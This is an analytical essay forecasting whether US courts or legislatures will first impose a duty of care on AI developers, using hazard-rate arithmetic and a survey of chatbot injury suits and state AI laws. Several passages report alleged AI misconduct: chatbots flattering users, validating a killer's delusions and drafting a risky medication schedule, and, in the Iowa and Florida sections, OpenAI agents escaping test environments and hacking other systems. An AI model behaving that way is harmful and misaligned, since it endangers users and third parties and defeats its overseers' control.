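Here c is the court rate, l is the legislatures' rate, T is the number of years ahead, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The part in large brackets is the chance that courts or legislatures set a duty within T years, and the fraction in front is the courts' share of that chance. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, a study of Covid patients, uses the same formula to estimate how many had died and how many had gone home after sixty days.

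The AI questions close at the end of 2030, about four years away. On the lawsuit clock, c is 0.0484 and l is 0.0245, for a combined rate of 0.0729. The chance that neither route produces a duty by then is exp(−4 × 0.0729), or about 75%. The remaining 25% is split in proportion to the rates. The courts' share is 0.0484 / 0.0729, or 66%, so they have about a 17% chance of coming first and legislatures have about 8%. On the sale clock, the same steps give courts 9%, legislatures 6% and neither 85%.

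Counting from the first lawsuit fits AI better, because families began suing over chatbot deaths in 2024 and the wait for a first lawsuit is already over. The 17% from that count is the more useful starting figure, but the zero in its statute column probably makes legislatures look slightly faster than they were.

Four events give only a rough estimate of the court rate. If duties arrive at random at a constant rate, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about a third of the estimate and nearly twice it. On the lawsuit clock, that is 1.8% to 9.1% a year. Pairing the slowest plausible courts with the fastest plausible legislatures, and then the reverse, across both clocks, gives courts a 3% to 30% chance of going first by the end of 2030 and legislatures a 2% to 17% chance. These pairings are deliberately extreme, but on this record alone, forecasts of 10% and 25% for courts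 would both be reasonable.

Sevilla and Erdil's method can be used to check the constant-rate formula. It gives the chance of no event as (1 + years ahead / years observed)^−(events + 1). For the courts on the lawsuit clock, that is (1 + 4/93)^−5, or 81%, compared with 82% from the constant-rate formula.

The same method gives a much higher estimate if AI's own record is the only precedent. ChatGPT has been available for four years without a general duty of care, so the rule gives an even chance that courts or legislatures will impose one in the next four, compared with about one in four based on the older technologies. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule forecasts events too soon when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions hold here, so the even chance is best treated as a rough upper limit.

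### Six more technologies

The four technologies are a small sample, and a forecaster can check them against others. Six more, in one line each:

| Technology | Courts | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, in service from 1807 | Applied the old rule that carriers must take care of passengers | Congress required hull and boiler inspections in 1838 |
| Railways, carrying passengers from 1830 | Applied the same rule | Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes in 1893 |
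| Aviation, with scheduled flights from 1914 | Had little to decide at first | Congress provided for licensed pilots and certified aircraft in 1926 |
| Medicines | New York's highest court held the maker of a mislabelled poison liable in 1852 | Congress banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs in 1906 |
| Asbestos | A federal appeals court held in 1973 that makers had to warn insulation workers | A federal limit on workplace exposure dates from 1971 |
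| Nuclear power, on the American grid from 1957 | Had no part in setting the first duties | Congress set up a licensing system in 1954 |

Courts came first in seven of the ten technologies, and legislatures came first in three (aviation, nuclear power and stored data). That is close to the 66% share for courts calculated with the formula. But if the 1966 cigarette label, the asbestos limit and Mississippi's law count as statutes, courts came first in only four.

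Neither exception required a legislature to overcome an industry that opposed regulation. The federal government had built the nuclear industry itself, and aircraft makers and airlines had asked Congress for rules because passengers' fear of flying hurt their business.

A new technology can also weaken a duty. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that locomotives and other powered machines led courts to replace strict liability with negligence. On that account, courts reacted early to the railways, but the change left injured people worse off because they now had to prove carelessness.

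### The products that left no record

All ten technologies are on the list because somebody eventually regulated them or sued successfully, so products that escaped both are missing. Sevilla and Erdil make the general point that if a forecaster's way of picking data guarantees that it contains an event, that event provides no evidence of how common such events are.

Ordinary software is a plausible omission. Companies have sold it for more than half a century and its faults have caused users large losses, but courts are still reluctant to treat it as a product.

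To gauge the possible error, suppose that for each of the four technologies there is a forgotten one that people have sued over for forty years without getting either kind of duty. That adds 160 years and no events to each column on the lawsuit clock. The court rate falls from 4.8% to 1.8% a year, and the chance that courts come first by 2030 falls from 17% to 7%. Nobody knows how many forgotten products there are, and an accurate count might change the answer more than any refinement of the formula.

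There isn't much data to repair this with. *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, an earlier attempt at the same exercise, reports that few researchers compile figures on how long regulation takes to reach a new technology. It estimates about thirty years for computer hacking, more than six for self-driving cars and more than five for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. The hacking estimate depends on where the count ends. Phone hackers were active by the mid-1960s, and Congress passed its main anti-hacking law in 1986, a lag of about twenty years. The notes count until serious prosecutions began, which gives thirty.

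Both "more than" figures are censored, meaning the waits had not ended when they were listed in 2013. The figure for trading was more than five years, but the European Union's main rules for it did not apply until January 2018, so the full wait was about twice that long. Recording it as a completed five-year wait would have made legislatures look much quicker than they were.

### Whether the rates are constant

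The formula assumes that the risk of a verdict is the same in the second year of litigation as in the twentieth, which fits the court record rather poorly. Every court duty arrived at least thirteen years after the first lawsuit. If courts produced duties at 4.8% a year from the start, the chance of four waits all lasting that long would be about 8%. That isn't conclusive, but it suggests a slow start followed by a higher rate. *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles* (Graham, 2012), a study of how injury law adapted to cars, aircraft, broadcasting and Tasers, describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Injured people and their lawyers don't know whether a claim exists or what it might be worth, so for a long time few of them sue.

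Legislatures probably act at a more uneven rate, because they respond to events. Claims Journal's *Rules of the Road Continue to Evade Driverless Cars* (2018) notes that most transport regulation has been reactive, and that Nader's book triggered it for cars. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* defends some of the delay, because regulators lack information early on, and rules written too soon may be badly framed or concern a product that soon disappears.

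A crisis can produce a narrow rule within weeks without bringing a broad statute any closer. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes in the "flash crash", and the Dow Jones index was down more than 9% at its worst. About five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, published rules for halting trading in individual shares, at first only those of larger companies. Three years after the crash, Congress still had not passed a law on high-frequency trading, according to the notes on regulatory lags.

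For AI, a slow start would mean 17% is too high for the next four years. A run of shocking cases would raise the estimate, though more for narrow statutes than for the general duty.

### Whether the routes are independent

Adding the two rates also assumes that neither route affects the other's speed, but in the historical cases each did. Illinois judges declined to create a duty to protect personal data because legislators had required only notice of a breach. The tobacco settlement led states to pass laws against companies that had not signed it. Gifford links the two routes over a longer period, arguing that later machines led to the statutes that compensated injured workers without a lawsuit.

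Fear of lawsuits can even lead legislatures to block them. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that commentators who expected a flood of injury suits over self-driving cars urged the federal government to preempt the suits before the cars were widely sold. Johnson thinks this was unwarranted. Forecasters should still account for this possibility, because the more likely courts seem to impose a duty, the harder companies will press Congress to remove the courts' power to do so.

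If a federal law barred such claims from court at the end of 2028, the formula with the lawsuit-clock rates gives a chance of roughly 9% that courts would already have acted by then, about half the figure for the full four years.

Medical statisticians have the same problem. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* explains that the death rate from one disease gives the chance of dying from it in a world without other diseases only if the diseases are independent, and that they often are not. One remedy, described in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, is to remove each patient from the group at risk at their first event of any kind.

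Doing the same here removes cars from the record in 1916, when courts acted, so the 52 years Congress took afterwards no longer count. On the lawsuit clock, that leaves 80 years of exposure, three court events and one statute. The rates are 3.5 / 80 for courts and 1.5 / 80 for legislatures, which give chances by 2030 of 15% and 7%. The main estimate barely changes, which is reassuring about the arithmetic, but the preemption problem remains because the rates still come from technologies for which Congress had not yet closed the courts to lawsuits.

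### Whether the old cases resemble AI

A forecaster who thinks chatbots have little in common with cigarettes can use only the two digital cases. On the lawsuit clock, courts then have two events in 33 years and legislatures have one in 20 years, which gives each a 23% chance of coming first by the end of 2030. With only three events, one of them the California security law with its wait of zero, this is weak evidence that legislatures are catching up. It is better evidence that the courts' lead in the larger sample comes mainly from cars and cigarettes.

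Using landmark rulings makes courts look slower than they should in this comparison, the opposite of the bias from the missing products. For the AI question, the first judgment of any trial court counts, however obscure, whereas *MacPherson* and *Dittman* were famous appeals. Kentucky's highest court had ruled against Olds Motor Works in 1911, the Cipollone family won a judgment in 1988 that an appeals court later set aside, and ChoicePoint accepted a court order on its data security in 2006. Using those earlier dates gives courts four events in 66 years and raises their chance of coming first by 2030 from 17% to 23%. Even earlier judgments may exist, because trial records from a century ago are hard to search.

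### Reasons to expect a faster or slower result

For courts to have an even chance of coming first by 2030, the court rate would have to be about 18.5% a year, nearly four times the historical rate. Most arguments that AI will move quickly cannot justify a multiple of roughly that size.

Fast adoption is the usual reason for expecting AI law to develop sooner, but it has brought lawsuits forward without shortening the litigation. Graham observes that early users of a technology have claims that are harder to identify and win than those that come once it has a mainstream audience. Cars took years to reach that audience, and ChatGPT took months. The long period without claims that Graham describes lasted only about two years for AI. Social media also spread quickly, but the litigation still took twenty years from the first suit, compared with sixteen for cars a century earlier.

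Experienced lawyers should help more. Glancy and colleagues describe how more than a century of car cases has made results so predictable that some firms settle small claims in bulk. Nobody can do that with chatbot claims yet, but the lawyers suing OpenAI can reuse the design arguments that worked against Snap and Meta, which took years to develop.

Writers on technology policy mostly expect law to be slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) cites Larry Downes's 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* for the idea that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. If Downes is right, the number of years law takes to respond should stay about the same however fast the products improve, and the court column is at least consistent with that. But a writer in Communications of the ACM, a magazine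 for computer scientists, expects judges to cope with driverless cars, since they have already decided whether a salvage company can take possession of a shipwreck by sending a robot submarine to it. The writer is more worried about harm that nobody could have foreseen.

That worry applies directly to chatbots, because negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a company can say it could not have predicted a particular conversation. Causation is also harder to prove than it was for MacPherson's wheel, since a person in crisis usually has other troubles. Graham adds two more sources of delay. Courts struggle to separate a new product's unreasonable risks from its perceived benefits, and they often rely on analogies based on outward form that become less apt over time. Several early cases could depend on whether a judge sees a chatbot as more like a website or an appliance, and Graham found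 that rules from unrepresentative first cases can last surprisingly long.

The First Amendment has already stopped or delayed many social media statutes, and it could slow both courts and legislatures on AI. Lobbying mainly slows legislatures. While the European Parliament was considering its rules on high-frequency trading, stock exchanges and their lobbyists met British members at least 49 times over about two years, according to the notes on regulatory lags. The rules still passed, years later. Lobbying Congress may also get companies a clause that blocks state courts, as it did for tobacco companies in 1969.

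The best evidence for a much higher rate comes from suits by state attorneys general. The tobacco decrees came four and a half years after Mississippi sued, and the Meta settlement came less than three years after the states' joint complaint. Two events in a little over seven years give a rate of about 34% a year, well above the 18.5% needed for courts to have an even chance of acting first. Both suits are on the list because they succeeded, so the true rate for state suits is certainly lower. But a rate a little over half as high would still make courts more likely than legislatures to act first, provided that the states suing OpenAI want a change to the product as well as money.

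## AI lawsuits and how far they have come

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 want a court order as well as money. They have asked judges to stop the company from building models that can improve themselves unless it can make sure they will be aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By early December 2026, no judge appeared to have issued such an order, and no suit over a chatbot injury appeared to have reached a judgment.

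Most of the litigation concerns harm to users, or to people whom users attacked. Private plaintiffs have filed at least 44 such suits against OpenAI: 33 in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, seven over a school shooting in Canada, three in a federal court in Florida, and one over a murder-suicide. Counting Texas, ten states have also sued the company. Nine of those states want a court to restrict the development of more powerful models, as do four nonprofit groups in a separate suit. Those requests are the closest the litigation comes to addressing catastrophic risk.

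| Cases | Court | Stage in early December 2026 | Next ruling to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Federal, Orlando | Settled | None |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases, including Raine v. OpenAI | State, San Francisco | One judge has all 33 | Whether the claims are legally sound |
| Lyons v. OpenAI (murder-suicide) | Federal, San Francisco | Proceeding alongside a related state case | Whether the claims are legally sound |
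| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Tallahassee | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | Whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Federal, San Francisco | Families sued in April 2026 | Whether OpenAI had to report the shooter |
| Florida v. OpenAI | State, Highlands County | Request for a temporary injunction pending | That request |
| Suits by eight other states | State courts in each | States sued in October 2026 | OpenAI's first challenges to the complaints |
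| Nonprofits v. five developers | State, San Francisco | Groups sued in November 2026 | Whether the groups may sue at all |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Federal appeals court, Atlanta | Appeal pending | Whether the verdict stands |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October.

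In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of reliable age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Google remained a defendant on the theory that it had supplied part of the technology.

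*AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) reports that the judge rejected, at the pleading stage, the claim that the First Amendment categorically protects such output. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' own First Amendment rights, so she could have ruled differently after hearing evidence. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the suit, overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that the First Amendment does not apply to such output.

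Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026, and Ryan and colleagues report that the two companies have settled several other suits since. The case leaves one trial judge's ruling, which other courts can follow or ignore. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will decide in this case whether a chatbot is a product.

Google is now being sued over its own products as well. In November, Claims Journal reported a suit alleging that a Google AI system in a school triggered a teenager's mental health crisis.

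### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This is useful evidence of a design defect because it suggests that a safer design was available and affordable. The parents have since amended their complaint to accuse the company of intentional misconduct, which could bring punitive damages.

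In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, noting that its terms bar minors from using the service without a parent's consent and bar everyone from using it for self-harm. It also disputed causation, arguing that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The misuse defence looks weaker than the causation defence, because California's consumer-expectations test covers misuse that a company could foresee, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents.

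The plaintiffs in seven other cases asked for a single judge to hear their cases and the Raines'. Three of them were suing over harm to themselves, not a relative's death. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and a bank suing for the estate of a murdered woman opposed it. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3 and coordinated twelve cases.

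Their disagreement is understandable. Murphy paused every case until a permanent judge took over, and he barred the parties from challenging the complaints or filing discovery motions in the meantime. The Raines, who had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs, lost much of their lead. OpenAI gained time and can now argue each legal question once instead of a dozen times, though a loss on any question could affect every case at once.

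The twelve cases had grown to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman is now handling all of them. He doesn't appear to have ruled on whether the claims are legally sound or to have set a trial date, although Ryan and colleagues wrote in August that they expected major rulings on AI injury claims by late 2026. He will probably pick a few cases for early trials, known as bellwethers, to show how the rest might fare. Appeals will go to California's First District Court of Appeal.

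Not all of these claims involve mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit in California state court by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. This is probably the chatbot suit most like MacPherson's complaint about his wheel.

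### When a user attacks someone else

In August 2025 a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued in state court, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in late December. According to the suits, ChatGPT had validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him.

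In April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to halt the second suit while the state case went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) quotes his "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue, since the state case concerns the mother's death and the federal one concerns the son's. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them anything. Seeborg may now rule before Schulman on whether California law treats ChatGPT as a product, though Schulman would not have to follow his ruling.

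The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University depend more on duty. Joshi sued OpenAI and the accused gunman on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died there (*Complaint*). Askins and Mall also sued OpenAI in the same court, each filing a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. According to Law360, OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to warn anyone.

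This is a strong argument under ordinary negligence law, which rarely makes one person responsible for stopping another's crime. The best-known exception is Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge threats, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write crime fiction or vent about their bosses. A general duty to report threats would require OpenAI to read a great many private conversations.

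The company's position is harder to defend in the seven suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Michigan Public (2026), the families allege that OpenAI's staff or systems had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that nobody told the police. They also allege that the shooter then opened a second account and continued the same conversations. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that filed the suits, says that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. OpenAI can still deny that it had a duty to report the account, but it can't easily claim that it had no warning.

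Judges can act quickly when the danger is ongoing. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order is temporary, so it does not resolve the forecast's user-protection question.

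### Florida's suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The complaint has ten counts, including consumer-protection violations, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The case then spent part of the summer in federal court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned it to state court in September after finding that complete preemption did not apply. That doctrine covers the rare fields where federal law so fully replaces state law that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue that federal law blocks particular claims. It may also try to move some of the October suits to federal court, which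 would delay those states by a few months as well.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion relies largely on recent failures, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. It cites OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by their models. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, which OpenAI will presumably emphasise.

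OpenAI replied that policy should cover the whole industry, not a single company. It had also paused training of its most capable models until it could add safeguards. The judge may see the pause as a reason not to issue an emergency order, or as evidence that the danger is real. The motion was still pending in mid-November. Even if Florida wins it, a temporary order would not settle the catastrophic-risk question.

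### The eight October suits

In their suits, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix list the evidence, including the app's age rating and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also object to how OpenAI collects children's data.

A deception claim avoids much of the difficulty of the private suits. The state doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and it hardly matters whether ChatGPT is a product, because the case is about OpenAI's own statements to the public. The First Amendment gives little protection to false claims made to sell something.

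A judgment solely about false advertising does not count as a binding safety duty in this forecast. If Nebraska won penalties because OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, the company could comply by changing its marketing. To count, the states would have to win on claims about the harm itself, or negotiate a settlement that changes the chatbot, as the states did with Meta.

Iowa has gone further than the others, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The count follows an incident in July 2026 in which, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments, found routes to the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. Such an incident can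 harm people who are not OpenAI customers. Iowa's count is unusual because it targets how a company develops its models rather than what it sells, and a judge who accepted it could act against dangerous models before their release.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model is aligned with human values, so a court could refuse to issue the order the eight states want on self-improving models because it is too vague. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for that reason. The New Mexico judge declined to restrict Meta's infinite scroll because rivals had the same feature, and OpenAI could similarly argue that its competitors could continue the research an order forced it to abandon.

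### A suit against five developers at once

On November 12, four nonprofit groups tried to avoid that problem by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together in San Francisco. They want an injunction against further development of the most advanced models, which they argue is a public nuisance. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. One of their lawyers, Matthew Platkin, was attorney general of New Jersey until January. New Jersey is one of the four states that took Meta to trial.

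The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes very badly, and a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements would make it hard for the companies to call such harm unforeseeable, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular company is acting unlawfully now.

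The groups first have to show that they can sue. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. In a 2023 case between a doctors' association and the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations by holding that staff time diverted to fighting a practice can satisfy it. The four groups could therefore plausibly meet a requirement that would stop most people worried about a future disaster from suing.

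If the lawsuits get that far, the companies will probably argue that whether to halt an industry is a question for legislators, as the Seventh Circuit said in 1966 about requiring crash-safe cars. A final order restricting even one of the five companies would resolve the catastrophic-risk question in favour of the courts.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest thing to a verdict against an AI product concerns a car, so the forecast excludes it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The suit began in 2021 and reached a jury in 2025. Jurors set compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owes a third of that plus punitive damages.

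Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he overrode the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator while he reached for his phone. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and marketed it in a way that made them trust it too much. The jury partly accepted both arguments.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The Florida State University suits are in the same region, so a published opinion on how Florida law divides blame between a careless user and a manufacturer could bind the judge who hears them, even though they involve a chatbot rather than a car.

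### Is ChatGPT a product?

Nearly all the private suits involve the same four disputes, and the families do not need to win every one. OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, The San Francisco Focal reports. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims fail and the families have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. That would be a setback, but they could still win, since the Los Angeles judge in the social media cases dismissed the same kind of claim and K.G.M. still won on negligence.

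OpenAI can draw on Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), in which two people nearly died after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with the help of an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book and held that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the opinion suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different.

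The families respond that they are suing over ChatGPT's design. Their petition for coordination lists a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, and prompts that keep a conversation going. OpenAI could change any of these features without deciding what ChatGPT may say on a given subject, much as Snap could remove its speed display without deleting anyone's messages.

That argument works better for a teenager who became dependent on ChatGPT than for the woman with epilepsy. Her parents are complaining about the content of ChatGPT's answer, so their case is closer to the one over the mushroom book. They can reply that Putnam only published someone else's text for the general public, whereas ChatGPT wrote a schedule for one patient who asked for it.

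### Is its output speech?

A California precedent from 1988 favours OpenAI. The parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company, CBS. In McCollum v. CBS, the Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment protected the songs, which did not urge listeners to kill themselves then and there. It added that the death was not foreseeable enough to support a negligence claim. The opinion is published, so Schulman has to follow it or find a reason it does not apply.

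A judge could distinguish a record from a conversation with ChatGPT. Osbourne had no idea who was listening to his record, while ChatGPT responds to one person who may have just described a suicide plan. Courts have treated private encouragement more severely than art. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who as a teenager had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. The court rejected the argument that her words were protected speech.

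Unlike Carter, a chatbot has no established intentions. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore argue that its output has no speaker and cannot be speech. OpenAI can reply that users have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produces it, the part of the speech argument that Conway took seriously in Garcia's case. The question is now before the federal court in Tallahassee, where Chabba's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

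### Does Section 230 apply?

Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, but OpenAI listed it among its defences against the Raines. That defence requires someone else to have written ChatGPT's answers, and the families say that ChatGPT wrote them itself.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with the one based on speech, because a company that calls a chatbot's words its own protected expression goes some way towards admitting that it provided them. Defendants can plead inconsistent defences, so OpenAI does not have to choose yet, but at trial it would have to rely more on one than the other.

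Section 230 matters least in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the claim that OpenAI should have called the police concerns what the company knew and did, and would be the same if ChatGPT had never replied. No court appears to have decided yet whether Section 230 covers a chatbot in a case about a death.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Causation may be the hardest point for the families to prove. Many of the people who died had been unwell or unhappy before they used ChatGPT, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide. In the shooting cases, a criminal's own decision comes between the chatbot and the victims. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help will persuade jurors, at least until the Raines' lawyers show them what ChatGPT wrote between those referrals.

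The families have better evidence than people who sued social media companies. K.G.M. had to connect years of scrolling with her depression, whereas a chatbot leaves a dated transcript. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. California's substantial-factor test also helps the families. The Tesla verdict showed that jurors will divide the blame even when the user was plainly at fault.

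In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case over accusations that ChatGPT had invented against a radio host. Ryan and colleagues read the ruling narrowly because the person who received the false answer knew it was false and never repeated it. The judge also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about accuracy and its efforts to reduce such errors. OpenAI can make the same argument about its suicide safeguards, and that could defeat a negligence claim. It would not defeat a strict liability claim, so OpenAI has good reason to keep insisting that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

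## AI safety laws in force and bills before legislatures

No court has entered a judgment in a chatbot injury case, but state legislatures have passed several AI safety laws. Of the six that matter most to the forecast, two were in force in early December 2026 and four take effect on January 1, 2027. None of the six limits how dangerous a model may be or requires reasonable care in general, so the questions about user protection and catastrophic risk remain open.

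| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | In force from | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents | January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | January 2027 | Disclosure |
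| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users they are talking to an AI, follow a suicide-prevention protocol, protect minors | January 2026 | User protection, specific steps only |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operators of companion chatbots | Similar, with stricter rules for minors | January 2027 | User protection, specific steps only |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Operators of companion chatbots | Similar | January 2027 | User protection, specific steps only |

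### The three frontier laws

Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert an authority that can help. State law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. A family suing a developer would therefore have to get the facts through discovery.

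New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audit measures a company against its own framework, so it can catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, but a developer that promised little can pass easily. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accordingly groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as rules on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting.

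### The standards that legislators dropped

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a safety standard that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to that of California's SB 53. If the original had taken effect, a legislature would have been the first to set a binding safety duty covering catastrophic risk.

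In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In October 2025, he signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed another, AB 1064, on the same day. AB 1064 would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom worried that such a broad rule could stop minors from using chatbots altogether.

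*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state AI bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The first federal car standards also largely mirrored what carmakers were already doing.

The pattern may be out of date, because the CSIS analysis stops at June 2026, before OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and before most of the state suits came in October. Illinois's SB 315 can't be used to tell whether those events changed the pattern, since the legislature had passed it by early June. The first real test will be the state sessions that begin in January 2027.

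### How the chatbot laws could help plaintiffs

SB 243 covers chatbots that give humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs, and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that a company uses only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that it isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors, which is narrower than a general duty of care. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

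Washington and Oregon also let users sue. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and restricts techniques that manipulate a child into prolonging an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

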